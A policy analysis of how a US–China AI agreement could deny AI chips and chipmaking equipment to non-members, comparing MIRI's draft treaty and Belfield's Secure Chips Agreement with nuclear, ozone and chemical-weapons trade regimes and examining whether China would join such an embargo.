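On August 6, 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, asked President Jimmy Carter for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023).

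Washington had more leverage than Moscow, which could supply intelligence but had little trade with South Africa to cut off. In a message that month, the U.S. State Department (1977) described the United States and France as South Africa's two most important nuclear suppliers. It pressed South Africa to promise not to develop or test nuclear explosives, to open all its facilities to inspection, and to join the NPT.

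South Africa denied that it planned a test, and none took place. Soviet newspapers accused the United States of helping South Africa get the bomb, but Soviet officials kept cooperating in private. The two governments then held high-level talks on proliferation every six months for much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The joint pressure did not end South Africa's weapons programme. South Africa had its own enrichment plant, and it secretly built six bombs before dismantling them and joining the NPT in 1991. The two superpowers prevented a nuclear test, which was the easiest step to detect because satellites could photograph the test shafts. Satellites could not measure how much uranium the plant had enriched, and by then South Africa no longer needed foreign suppliers for the remaining steps.

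### Full safeguards and the exception for India

The 1975 guidelines required safeguards only on what a country imported and what it produced with the imports, so a government could buy an inspected power reactor and still build an uninspected plant. Canada wanted exporters to insist on "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France refused, because this would impose the NPT's obligations on countries that had not signed it. The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because of this dispute.

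The group met again only after the 1991 Gulf War, which revealed how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. In April 1992 the members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new exports to countries without recognised nuclear weapons, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced. Canada had proposed this rule 17 years earlier. The members also agreed to control some 65 types of dual-use goods. An AI agreement could copy the safeguards rule by refusing chips to any country that did not open all its large data centres to inspectors, including those with chips from other sources.

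India kept its weapons facilities closed to inspectors, so the 1992 rule barred most nuclear sales to it. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an exception for India by consensus, based on an American draft (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008). India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian ones, and align its export controls with the group's (Nonpro Archive, *India NSG Exemption*, 2008). It did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons.

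Supporters could point out that these commitments were better than none, and that 34 years of restrictions had not disarmed India. But other countries had given up the option of nuclear weapons to get the same trade. The exception also made the rule harder to defend elsewhere. China, which joined the group in 2004, continued to build reactors for Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards either. China argued that an earlier agreement covered the reactors, much as France had insisted in 1975 on protecting its existing contracts.

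The controls had mixed results. By the end of the 1970s, France had dropped plans to help Pakistan and South Korea extract plutonium, and South Korea never built a bomb. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead. Its buyers looked in Britain for inverters, which regulate the power supply of enrichment centrifuges. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, and the 1975 list did not cover such goods. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The suppliers could delay a determined government and raise its costs, but they rarely stopped one willing to keep trying for decades.

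### CoCom and the same rival as a target

While the United States worked with the Soviet Union on nuclear exports, it also led the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a group of suppliers that included most NATO countries and Japan. CoCom operated from 1950 to 1994, and its members kept computers, precision machine tools and other advanced goods from the Soviet bloc and, less strictly in later years, from China. The Soviet Union could not gain access by accepting inspections, so it had good reason to smuggle the goods or make its own. In the early 1980s it illegally obtained Japanese and Norwegian equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

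American chip controls on China resemble CoCom much more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Cold War suggests that the United States can treat a rival as a target and a partner at the same time. In 1974 President Gerald Ford told officials to hold to the American position in CoCom on a question of Soviet uranium while keeping the atmosphere there cooperative on nuclear matters, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

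But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and could enrich its own uranium, so it lost very little by helping to keep enrichment plants from other countries. The Cold War has no good parallel for China's position. China is short of the chips it would help to withhold, and its partner in the scheme would be the United States, which is denying it those chips.

### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

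The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so the members' cuts would have achieved little if factories had moved to countries outside the agreement.

Article 4 of the protocol therefore restricts trade with non-members. From January 1990, members could not import the main CFCs from them, and from January 1993 they could not export CFCs to them, according to UNEP's *Article 4*. Members also agreed to ban imports of certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They would then consider banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

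A non-member could avoid the trade bans without joining if the members found that it was obeying the protocol's limits and had submitted data to prove it. An AI agreement could include a similar exception for a country like France, which might be willing to follow a training limit but not to sign a treaty written by Washington and Beijing.

South Korea is the best-known example of a country under pressure from Article 4. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Cutting off its supply would therefore not have been enough to make it join the Protocol. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to markets that Article 4 might have closed, and it joined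 in 1992.

A year later, a panel of experts concluded that a ban on products made with CFCs was impractical. CFCs used to clean a circuit board leave no detectable trace, and testing other products for traces would have cost far more than it was worth, so the members dropped the idea. The threat of a ban may have helped persuade South Korea to join before the panel found that the ban was unenforceable.

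### Trade bans and money

Few developing countries except Mexico joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990, even though its trade restrictions had been public since 1987 and it gave them ten extra years to make the cuts. India and China said they would join only if they received enough financial help. In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly and reached 163 countries by 1997. It became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

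The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the fund. It suggested that the fund brought in India and China, which left the remaining outsiders so few countries to trade with that joining was clearly in their interest. This is plausible, but the OECD did not test it statistically. Brack, who wrote a 1996 study of the protocol's trade rules, thought the rules had contributed significantly to attracting members.

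*Why Cooperate?*, a 2003 paper by Beron and colleagues, disputes that trade rules made the Montreal Protocol more attractive. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* cites this objection but finds that, across 647 environmental treaties, those with more trade restrictions tended to gain more members after the treaties took effect. In one of the more direct cases, Belize, Honduras and Panama joined an Atlantic tuna convention after its members restricted imports of fish from the three countries' ships. The pattern across treaties is weaker evidence, because governments may put trade restrictions into treaties they already expect others to join.

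Cheap substitutes also mattered. The American company DuPont, a leading CFC producer, announced in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives. Many replacements were cheaper than industry had predicted, and some saved companies money. Dugoua (2021) reports that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade. The trade bans therefore pressed outsiders to give up a product that was already becoming obsolete.

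The protocol's members can also tighten its limits quickly. Changes to the deadlines for chemicals it already covers bind every member six months after a decision, without ratification by each country. Adding new chemicals does require ratification. By 1997, only 72 of the 163 members had ratified the 1992 amendment, and the rest counted as outsiders for the chemicals it added. An AI agreement would need a similarly quick procedure to adjust its computing limit as training methods improve.

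### Chemicals with ordinary uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and divides dangerous chemicals into three groups, called schedules. Its trade rules depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it, as Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain:

| Group | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
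| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use and the users, and promises no resale |

An AI agreement could use similar grades, with a ban on selling large clusters to outsiders and a certificate for a few servers.

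Rautenbach and Kumar work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. They write that its trade rules helped to promote universal membership. The convention now has 193 members, but they don't estimate how many would have joined without the rules. The rules gave chemical companies a reason to favour joining. In 1997 the American industry's trade association warned that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention that April.

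Governments that wanted chemical weapons were harder to persuade. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria stayed out for 16 years after the convention took effect and accumulated about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States threatened air strikes and then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove the weapons. Pressure from these two rival powers made Syria join, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had violated the convention by using sarin again in 2017.

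The trade rules also depend on each member's own laws. In July 2024, 29 members had no legislation to carry out the convention, and another 36 had only some of the basic measures, according to the OPCW (2024). Exporters and importers often report amounts that do not match. A US–China agreement could have the same problem if it relied on many countries to stop resales of chips.

### Which conditions AI chips meet

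Trade restrictions worked best when there were few suppliers, inspectors could see the goods, members gained something real, and outsiders had an acceptable substitute for what they gave up. AI chips meet the first condition well and the others only partly.

| Condition | Nuclear technology | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes in 1975, fewer barriers later | Yes at first | Yes |
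| Visible goods | Reactors, but not all centrifuge plants | CFCs and refrigerators, but not cleaned electronics | Large data centres, but not small clusters |
| Benefit for members | Reactors and fuel | Markets, money and extra time | Chips, if outsiders cannot get them |
| Acceptable substitute | Imported fuel for power, nothing equivalent for weapons | Yes, often cheap | Smaller models for many uses |

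The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods, by Belfield's count of manufacturers. The foreign direct product rule also gives the United States power over foreign suppliers that Kissinger did not have over France. But a few large customers could ask for exceptions, as India did.

How easy a violation is to hide depends on where the limit is set. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but the thousand or so needed to break the limit in MIRI's draft would fit in one large room. A customer using a finished model cannot easily tell how much computing went into training it, just as a buyer cannot easily tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with CFCs. The United States and China could threaten to keep AI services from non-members out of their markets, but they would probably need inspections at the data centre to know which services broke the rules.

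Most countries can already buy American chips without signing an AI agreement, so Washington and Beijing would be threatening to cut off these sales and then offering them back as a reward. Many governments would resent this. The ozone agreement made a similar threat, but it also offered money and a ten-year delay. Several draft AI agreements copy the nuclear bargain by promising chips to countries that accept inspections. A firm promise of supply, or help paying for data centres, might persuade countries that chip sales alone would not.

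It would also help if the United States and China accepted limits on themselves. The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons, which strengthened the French complaint about a cartel. By contrast, the rich countries that wrote the ozone agreement accepted earlier deadlines than everyone else.

Companies that want to use AI have many substitutes for the most powerful models. If the training limit were high, a hospital or a bank could do most of its work with models below it. Governments that want the most powerful models have few substitutes. A government that saw frontier AI as essential to its security would be in Pakistan's position, and might accept years of expense to get around the controls.

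The ozone agreement could also tolerate a good deal of leakage, which an AI agreement may not be able to do. China's consumption of CFCs and related chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and smugglers sold CFCs illegally, yet the agreement still succeeded because the damage depended on the world's total emissions. An AI limit meant to slow a general race could likewise survive some violations, but a single successful violation could defeat a limit meant to prevent anyone from building a particular dangerous model.

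## Draft agreements that deny chips to non-members

Two proposals detail how an AI agreement could deny chips to countries that don't join. MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI everywhere. It puts the United States and China jointly in charge. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed the Secure Chips Agreement in 2024, which would let countries keep building frontier models if they regulated them well. He expected China to be outside the agreement.

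### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. A company could train a new model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. It would also have to hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

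Scher and colleagues deliberately set these limits below the 2025 frontier. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with published parameters. Nobody could stop people from using those models, so the limit on further training is meant only to prevent substantial changes to them.

Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough connection linked them. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, but 10²⁴ would take years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The search would be harder still in countries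 outside the agreement, which would not declare their chips or admit inspectors.

### Two governments with vetoes

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would run the agreement. It would act only when both countries agreed, and it could admit other members. A technical body would track chips, organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions, and both would receive all the information it collected, including other countries' declarations.

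These vetoes would affect outsiders and members differently. An outsider gets no chips by default, so it would still get none if Washington and Beijing disagreed about making an exception. Punishing a member would take a joint decision, so either government could protect a favoured partner that broke the rules. This is a realistic worry, since the United States has defended nuclear trade with India, as China has with Pakistan.

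*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shares control among more countries. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority. The agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. This version would probably be easier for France or India to accept, but harder for the United States and China.

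Under Article I of the November draft, members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says that members would not themselves have to enforce the ban against non-members. China could decline to join American sanctions against a country, for example, as long as it did not obstruct them. But the draft doesn't define obstruction. If China kept buying that country's oil, the United States might say that China was impeding the sanctions, and the Council could not settle the dispute unless both governments agreed.

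### What outsiders could not buy

The duty to withhold chips is much firmer. Under Article VI, no member may sell AI chips or the equipment for making them without the technical body's authorisation. The body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse them to outsiders. China would therefore have a presumption of approval for buying American accelerators, the opposite of its treatment under current US controls.

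Chipmaking equipment is subject to a stricter rule than chips, because a factory can make chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. A country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Each sale of equipment would therefore need the whole Council's consent, even between members. ASML would need American and Chinese approval to supply a factory in South Korea. An American toolmaker would need the same approval to supply a factory in Arizona, which Congress seems very unlikely to accept.

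Article VI also requires authorisation before non-members can be sent other chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which would include the processors in most phones and laptops. This would put great pressure on a country that stayed out, but it would also affect many people who were not involved in AI development and give the technical body an enormous number of sales to review.

Outsiders would keep one important source of computing. A hospital in a country that refused to join, for example, could still rent AI chips in a member country, under the same monitoring and training limits as everyone else. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that members could also ban these rentals, or even stop outsiders from using finished models over the internet.

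MIRI describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later. If it began that way, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all start as non-members, and American firms would normally have to stop supplying TSMC with the equipment it uses to make American chips. To avoid this, the main supplier countries would have to join at the start, or the trade ban would have to begin later, as it did in the ozone agreement.

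Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty with Beijing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it is not a party to the NPT but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### From refused sales to military force

Article XII describes what members could do if an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway. They would normally begin with sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre.

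The draft allows such attacks only as a last resort and requires members to limit harm to civilians. The attacking government would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the target's regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The draft's conditions for using force are broad. Under its definitions, any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. If a Brazilian company outside the agreement trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 to answer customers' questions, the training would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and so meet that definition. No government is likely to bomb a data centre over a customer-service model, but one that did could cite the text as justification. A member could also attack without the Council's permission. The Council would review the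 attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

Article XII has a weak legal basis. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few governments accept that a distant threat is enough. Washington and Beijing can promise not to object to each other's attacks, but they cannot waive Brazil's right not to be attacked. In the version on the book's website, the writers acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law".

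Scher and colleagues reply that governments would use force against a threat this serious regardless of any treaty, and that announcing this in advance makes deterrence more effective. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Their argument is reasonable if governments are convinced, as MIRI is, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If they are not, the article could frighten the countries it is supposed to attract. The ban on taking territory might not reassure Taiwan, which Beijing already claims.

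### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models his proposed agreement on the NPT's safeguards rule. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries with adequate regulation of frontier AI. An International AI Agency, patterned on the IAEA, would set the standards and check whether countries met them. A country that failed could improve its rules and be reassessed.

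Under adequate regulation, governments would require companies to assess the risks before their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and let independent experts test the resulting models. They would not ban large models. Belfield would begin this extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would prohibit a run.

Belfield would build the system in four phases. The first is a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number and records every transfer. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. He would then add custody rules, which make the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing, and random audits of suppliers and data centres.

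The third phase adds security features to the chips themselves. A chip might confirm its location, be unable to work in a large cluster, or slow down unless it kept receiving a valid digital certificate. Several governments could also share control, so that a large training run would start only if all of them approved it. In the last phase, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the system.

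This order would let the United States and its allies build the registry, audits and chip features before anyone agreed on an AI treaty, because all three would help to enforce existing export controls. But Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades, and he points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model rules for inspections.

Belfield's design would need changes before the United States and China could run it together. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage, and would offer China chips only if others could verify its assurances. In a joint scheme, China would want a say in the standards. The United States might have trouble meeting them, because President Trump has revoked the order behind the reporting requirements that Belfield hoped to build on.

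### What each design asks of a country

| | MIRI's draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for denying chips | The country has not joined | The country lacks certified regulation |
| Who decides | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | An international agency |
| What members may train | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² | Models of any size that regulators allow |
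| What members gain | Chips, shared computing and technical help | Chips, common standards and help using AI |
| Chipmaking equipment | Stricter rule than for chips, even between members | Controls on the most advanced equipment, with no stricter rule |

If France joined MIRI's agreement, a French company that wanted to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would have to give up the project. Under Belfield's agreement, the company could train the model without the extra checks, provided the agency had certified France's regulation.

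Belfield's offer would be much easier for France to accept, but it would give less protection, because a certified regulator could still approve a model that turned out to be dangerous. A country could also keep its certificate long enough to build a chip industry and then repeal its regulations, which MIRI's equipment rule is designed to prevent.

### Would nearly every country join?

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract "nearly all other states" because of the two countries' influence, the benefits of membership and the threat of sanctions. They also think governments will want to join once they understand the danger. This is their judgement, and they don't estimate which countries would refuse.

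It seems plausible that most countries would join, because a country with a few hundred AI chips and no frontier developer would give up little and keep its access to new chips. In a reply to critics, MIRI says that richer members should help poorer ones with costs and technical support, and that the founders could pay for most of the early monitoring.

The claim is much weaker for countries with serious AI ambitions. France, Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would have to stop their most advanced work and let American and Chinese inspectors examine their companies' code, in return for chips they can mostly buy already. The draft says that the permanent members of the Security Council and other powerful countries will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, so they have little reason to fear an attack under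 Article XII.

The coalition would also need the main supplier countries early, and they could demand seats on the Council in return. The draft allows for this, but each new seat would add another veto.

Even near-universal membership might not be enough. The NPT has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal, so an AI agreement with the NPT's record would fail by MIRI's standard. The draft also has to show that members could stop the few countries that refused to join. That depends more on how many chips those countries have than on how many governments have signed.

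### Objections and replies

MIRI accepts that outsiders could damage the agreement long before they came close to superintelligence. Researchers might move to countries where their work was still legal, and companies might secretly move projects there. Research there could also reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Developers outside the agreement could sell cheaper and more capable services, which would lead companies inside it to lobby their governments to withdraw.

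MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition and pay former AI researchers to do safer work. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere, and could arrest people who moved abroad to do it. The import ban is the most promising of these measures, because few AI companies could easily give up both the American and Chinese markets. The research ban would not cover foreigners working outside the coalition, such as a French scientist in France if France had not joined. MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

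MIRI also presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is an odd choice, since it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Belfield raises three objections to his own plan. It would encourage smuggling and other ways around the controls, it would divide countries into those allowed advanced chips and those not, and it might antagonise China. He answers that American export controls already have these effects and are likely to continue. That is a fair reply for China but not for Norway, which can buy advanced chips freely today and would face a new restriction. He also judged smuggling to be fairly insignificant in 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, which makes his judgment hard to defend.

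Critics of an IAEA for AI have argued that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons but don't agree on the danger of AI, and that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield responds that official tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, and that training can be inspected because it needs large buildings, expensive chips and a lot of electricity. He is convincing about training, but inspecting it doesn't help with a finished model that anyone can copy. Better evidence also might not lead governments to agree, and an agency can't certify countries until its members agree on what to require.

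The most obvious objection is that no government has the political will for any of this. MIRI says in its summary that policies often lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and suggests that a crisis or public pressure could change minds. In the meantime, it proposes smaller steps such as joint promises, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. Neither government has publicly committed to the later steps.

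### Writing a clause on non-members

A US–China agreement would probably do best to combine parts of both designs. It could deny chips to any country that exceeds the training limit or refuses inspections, whether or not it has signed. The ozone agreement similarly spared non-members that kept to its limits. MIRI's rule is simpler to apply, because anyone can see who has signed, but it punishes non-members that do nothing dangerous.

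The clause should cover AI chips and the equipment for making them, but not phones or laptops. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow rule would affect far fewer buyers than one covering all chips. MIRI's stricter treatment of equipment makes sense, but a veto over sales inside the United States or China would be a large concession for either government.

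The hardest choice is how to handle a member's withdrawal. MIRI's draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Without such a rule, a government could join, fill its data centres with chips and then leave. But the rule would give the United States and China power over billions of dollars of a member's property, and a government that had decided to leave might refuse to comply.

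Renting computing power to new members would avoid much of this problem, because a country that left would have fewer chips to surrender. Scher and Thiergart note that keeping AI chips in fewer countries also reduces the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need. But many governments want data centres on their own territory so that nobody else can switch them off.

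## Whether China would help enforce limits on other countries

A government that can't buy American chips for its own data centre can ask Huawei for Ascend chips instead. If Huawei sells them, American companies lose the order and the country can still break the training limit. The United States would therefore need China to refuse to sell to the same buyers, and Beijing has long campaigned against such restrictions.

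### When one supplier refuses and the other sells

Suppose a country outside the agreement wants to buy enough chips to break the limit. The order would bring $5 billion in profit, and the country would split the order between the United States and China if both were willing to sell.

| | China refuses | China sells |
|---|---|---|
| US refuses | Neither earns anything, and the limit holds | China earns $5 billion, and the limit fails |
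| US sells | The US earns $5 billion, and the limit fails | Each earns $2.5 billion, and the limit fails |

If China expects the United States to sell, refusing would cost China $2.5 billion and protect nothing, so China does better by selling. The United States faces the same choice, so when each expects the other to sell, both will sell, however worried they are about AI.

Whether the two governments could refuse together depends on how much each values the limit. If it is worth $4 billion to each, both gain more by refusing together than by selling together, but each would gain even more by taking the whole order while the other refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the limit is worth $6 billion to each, neither would gain by breaking a joint refusal, but each would still have to trust the other, because a government that refuses alone loses both the sale and the limit. At that value,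 a government should refuse only if it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to refuse too. At $20 billion, 14% is enough. Two governments that feared a catastrophe would therefore need much less trust in each other than two that thought the limit mildly useful.

Repeated orders can make a joint refusal more stable. Suppose the same order comes up every year and the limit is worth $4 billion a year. A supplier that sold secretly would gain an extra $1 billion a year until the other found out and began selling too. From then on, it would be $1.5 billion a year worse off than if both had kept refusing. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the other side would notice within a year and both expect the agreement to last. Shared records of chip shipments would help, as would paying Huawei for lost orders. Tariffs would also be a better punishment for a forbidden sale than a matching sale,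 which would give the outsider even more chips.

China is a much smaller supplier than the United States, but it has enough chips to matter even if the limit is loose. In theory, about 10,700 Ascend chips, less than 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year.

### Chinese chips and cloud services abroad

Huawei has only begun to sell AI computing outside China, and there is no public total for its Ascend exports. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that Malaysia was considering Huawei again in September 2026, this time the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Malaysia would have been the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese accelerators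 over American ones, but it had not signed anything, and the number of chips was unclear. If Ascend chips give as much computing per dollar as H100s did in 2025, a tenth of that budget would buy enough chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

Huawei is exploring Egypt as another market, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). It was also considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

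Huawei Cloud began renting clusters of Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950, to customers abroad on November 30, two months after their launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. In 40 days, a cluster as fast as about 580 H100s, running at half its peak speed, could reach the limit in MIRI's draft.

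Chinese companies may soon have many more American chips in their data centres abroad. The US has licensed several of them to buy Nvidia's H200, but Beijing requires most of each company's allowance to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Beijing could set rules for these chips through the companies that own them, much as Washington can for an American company's data centre in Malaysia.

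China has the legal power to restrict all of this. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require licences for listed goods and impose temporary controls on unlisted goods for up to two years at a time. The government keeps finding new uses for these powers. TechNode reported that it introduced controls on certain robots at the start of December.

Helping to enforce limits would be difficult for China because it would have to refuse to supply chips to friendly countries. France and Japan are unlikely to build a frontier project on Huawei chips whatever Beijing decides, so a Chinese promise not to supply them would add little. Malaysia, Egypt and Brazil are more likely customers, and Beijing is courting all three. The US has a similar problem with its own allies, but it would be asking China to give up markets that Huawei is only starting to win.

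### Rare earths and China's own long arm

China can also withhold rare earths, 17 metals used in products such as the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply. A country that lost access to them could still train AI models, because it would be buying finished chips. But the loss could badly hurt its carmakers and arms manufacturers, so China could withhold them as a general sanction. China could also pressure the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose chip and equipment makers would have to cooperate in any embargo.

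In October 2025 China wrote rules that would have extended this power to goods made abroad. A Japanese company that made magnets with Chinese dysprosium would have needed Beijing's permission to sell them to a customer in Brazil if the Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of their value. The comparable US threshold for foreign goods with controlled US content is generally 25%. The Chinese rules also covered certain magnets that foreign companies made with Chinese technology, even if the magnets contained no Chinese rare earths. The US foreign direct product rule works on the same principle.

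Beijing also planned to review applications case by case if the buyer would use the materials to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. This is the closest Chinese law comes to an export control aimed at AI in other countries. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, 2025, but in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the rules for a year. As a result, nobody knows how well Chinese officials could have traced a small amount of dysprosium through another country's factories.

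The year ended without a settlement, and on November 9, 2026, the day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to expire, China's Commerce Ministry extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Washington formalised its side of the extended truce at about the same time. The US suspension of the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies also ends on January 10. The matching dates suggest that each government is suspending its rule in exchange for the other doing the same.

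Other Chinese controls remain in force. Exporters have needed licences for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, since April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users, although its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US remains suspended until January 27 (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

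### Why Beijing might refuse

Chinese officials often object when the US applies its laws to companies in other countries, which they call "long-arm jurisdiction". When BIS restricted chip sales to five countries and Chinese access to overseas data centres in November 2026, the foreign ministry called the rule long-arm jurisdiction and "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

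These statements are weaker evidence than they look. China was the target of the November rule, so its anger is a poor guide to how it would respond to a rule it had helped write for other countries. The rare-earth rules also show that Beijing will claim authority over foreign-made goods when it suits China. Chinese diplomats usually direct their objections at "unilateral" sanctions, meaning those the UN Security Council has not authorised. China might therefore accept a measure the Council approved, though Britain and France could veto one aimed at themselves.

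China's promises to poorer countries are a bigger obstacle. In 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed forming "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. A year later, China sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, and more than 140 countries backed it. An embargo run by the US and China would look very much like the kind of exclusive group Xi's initiative opposed.

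Beijing has since built an organisation around this promise. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was presumably objecting to American controls, but the objection would apply equally to a Chinese refusal to sell.

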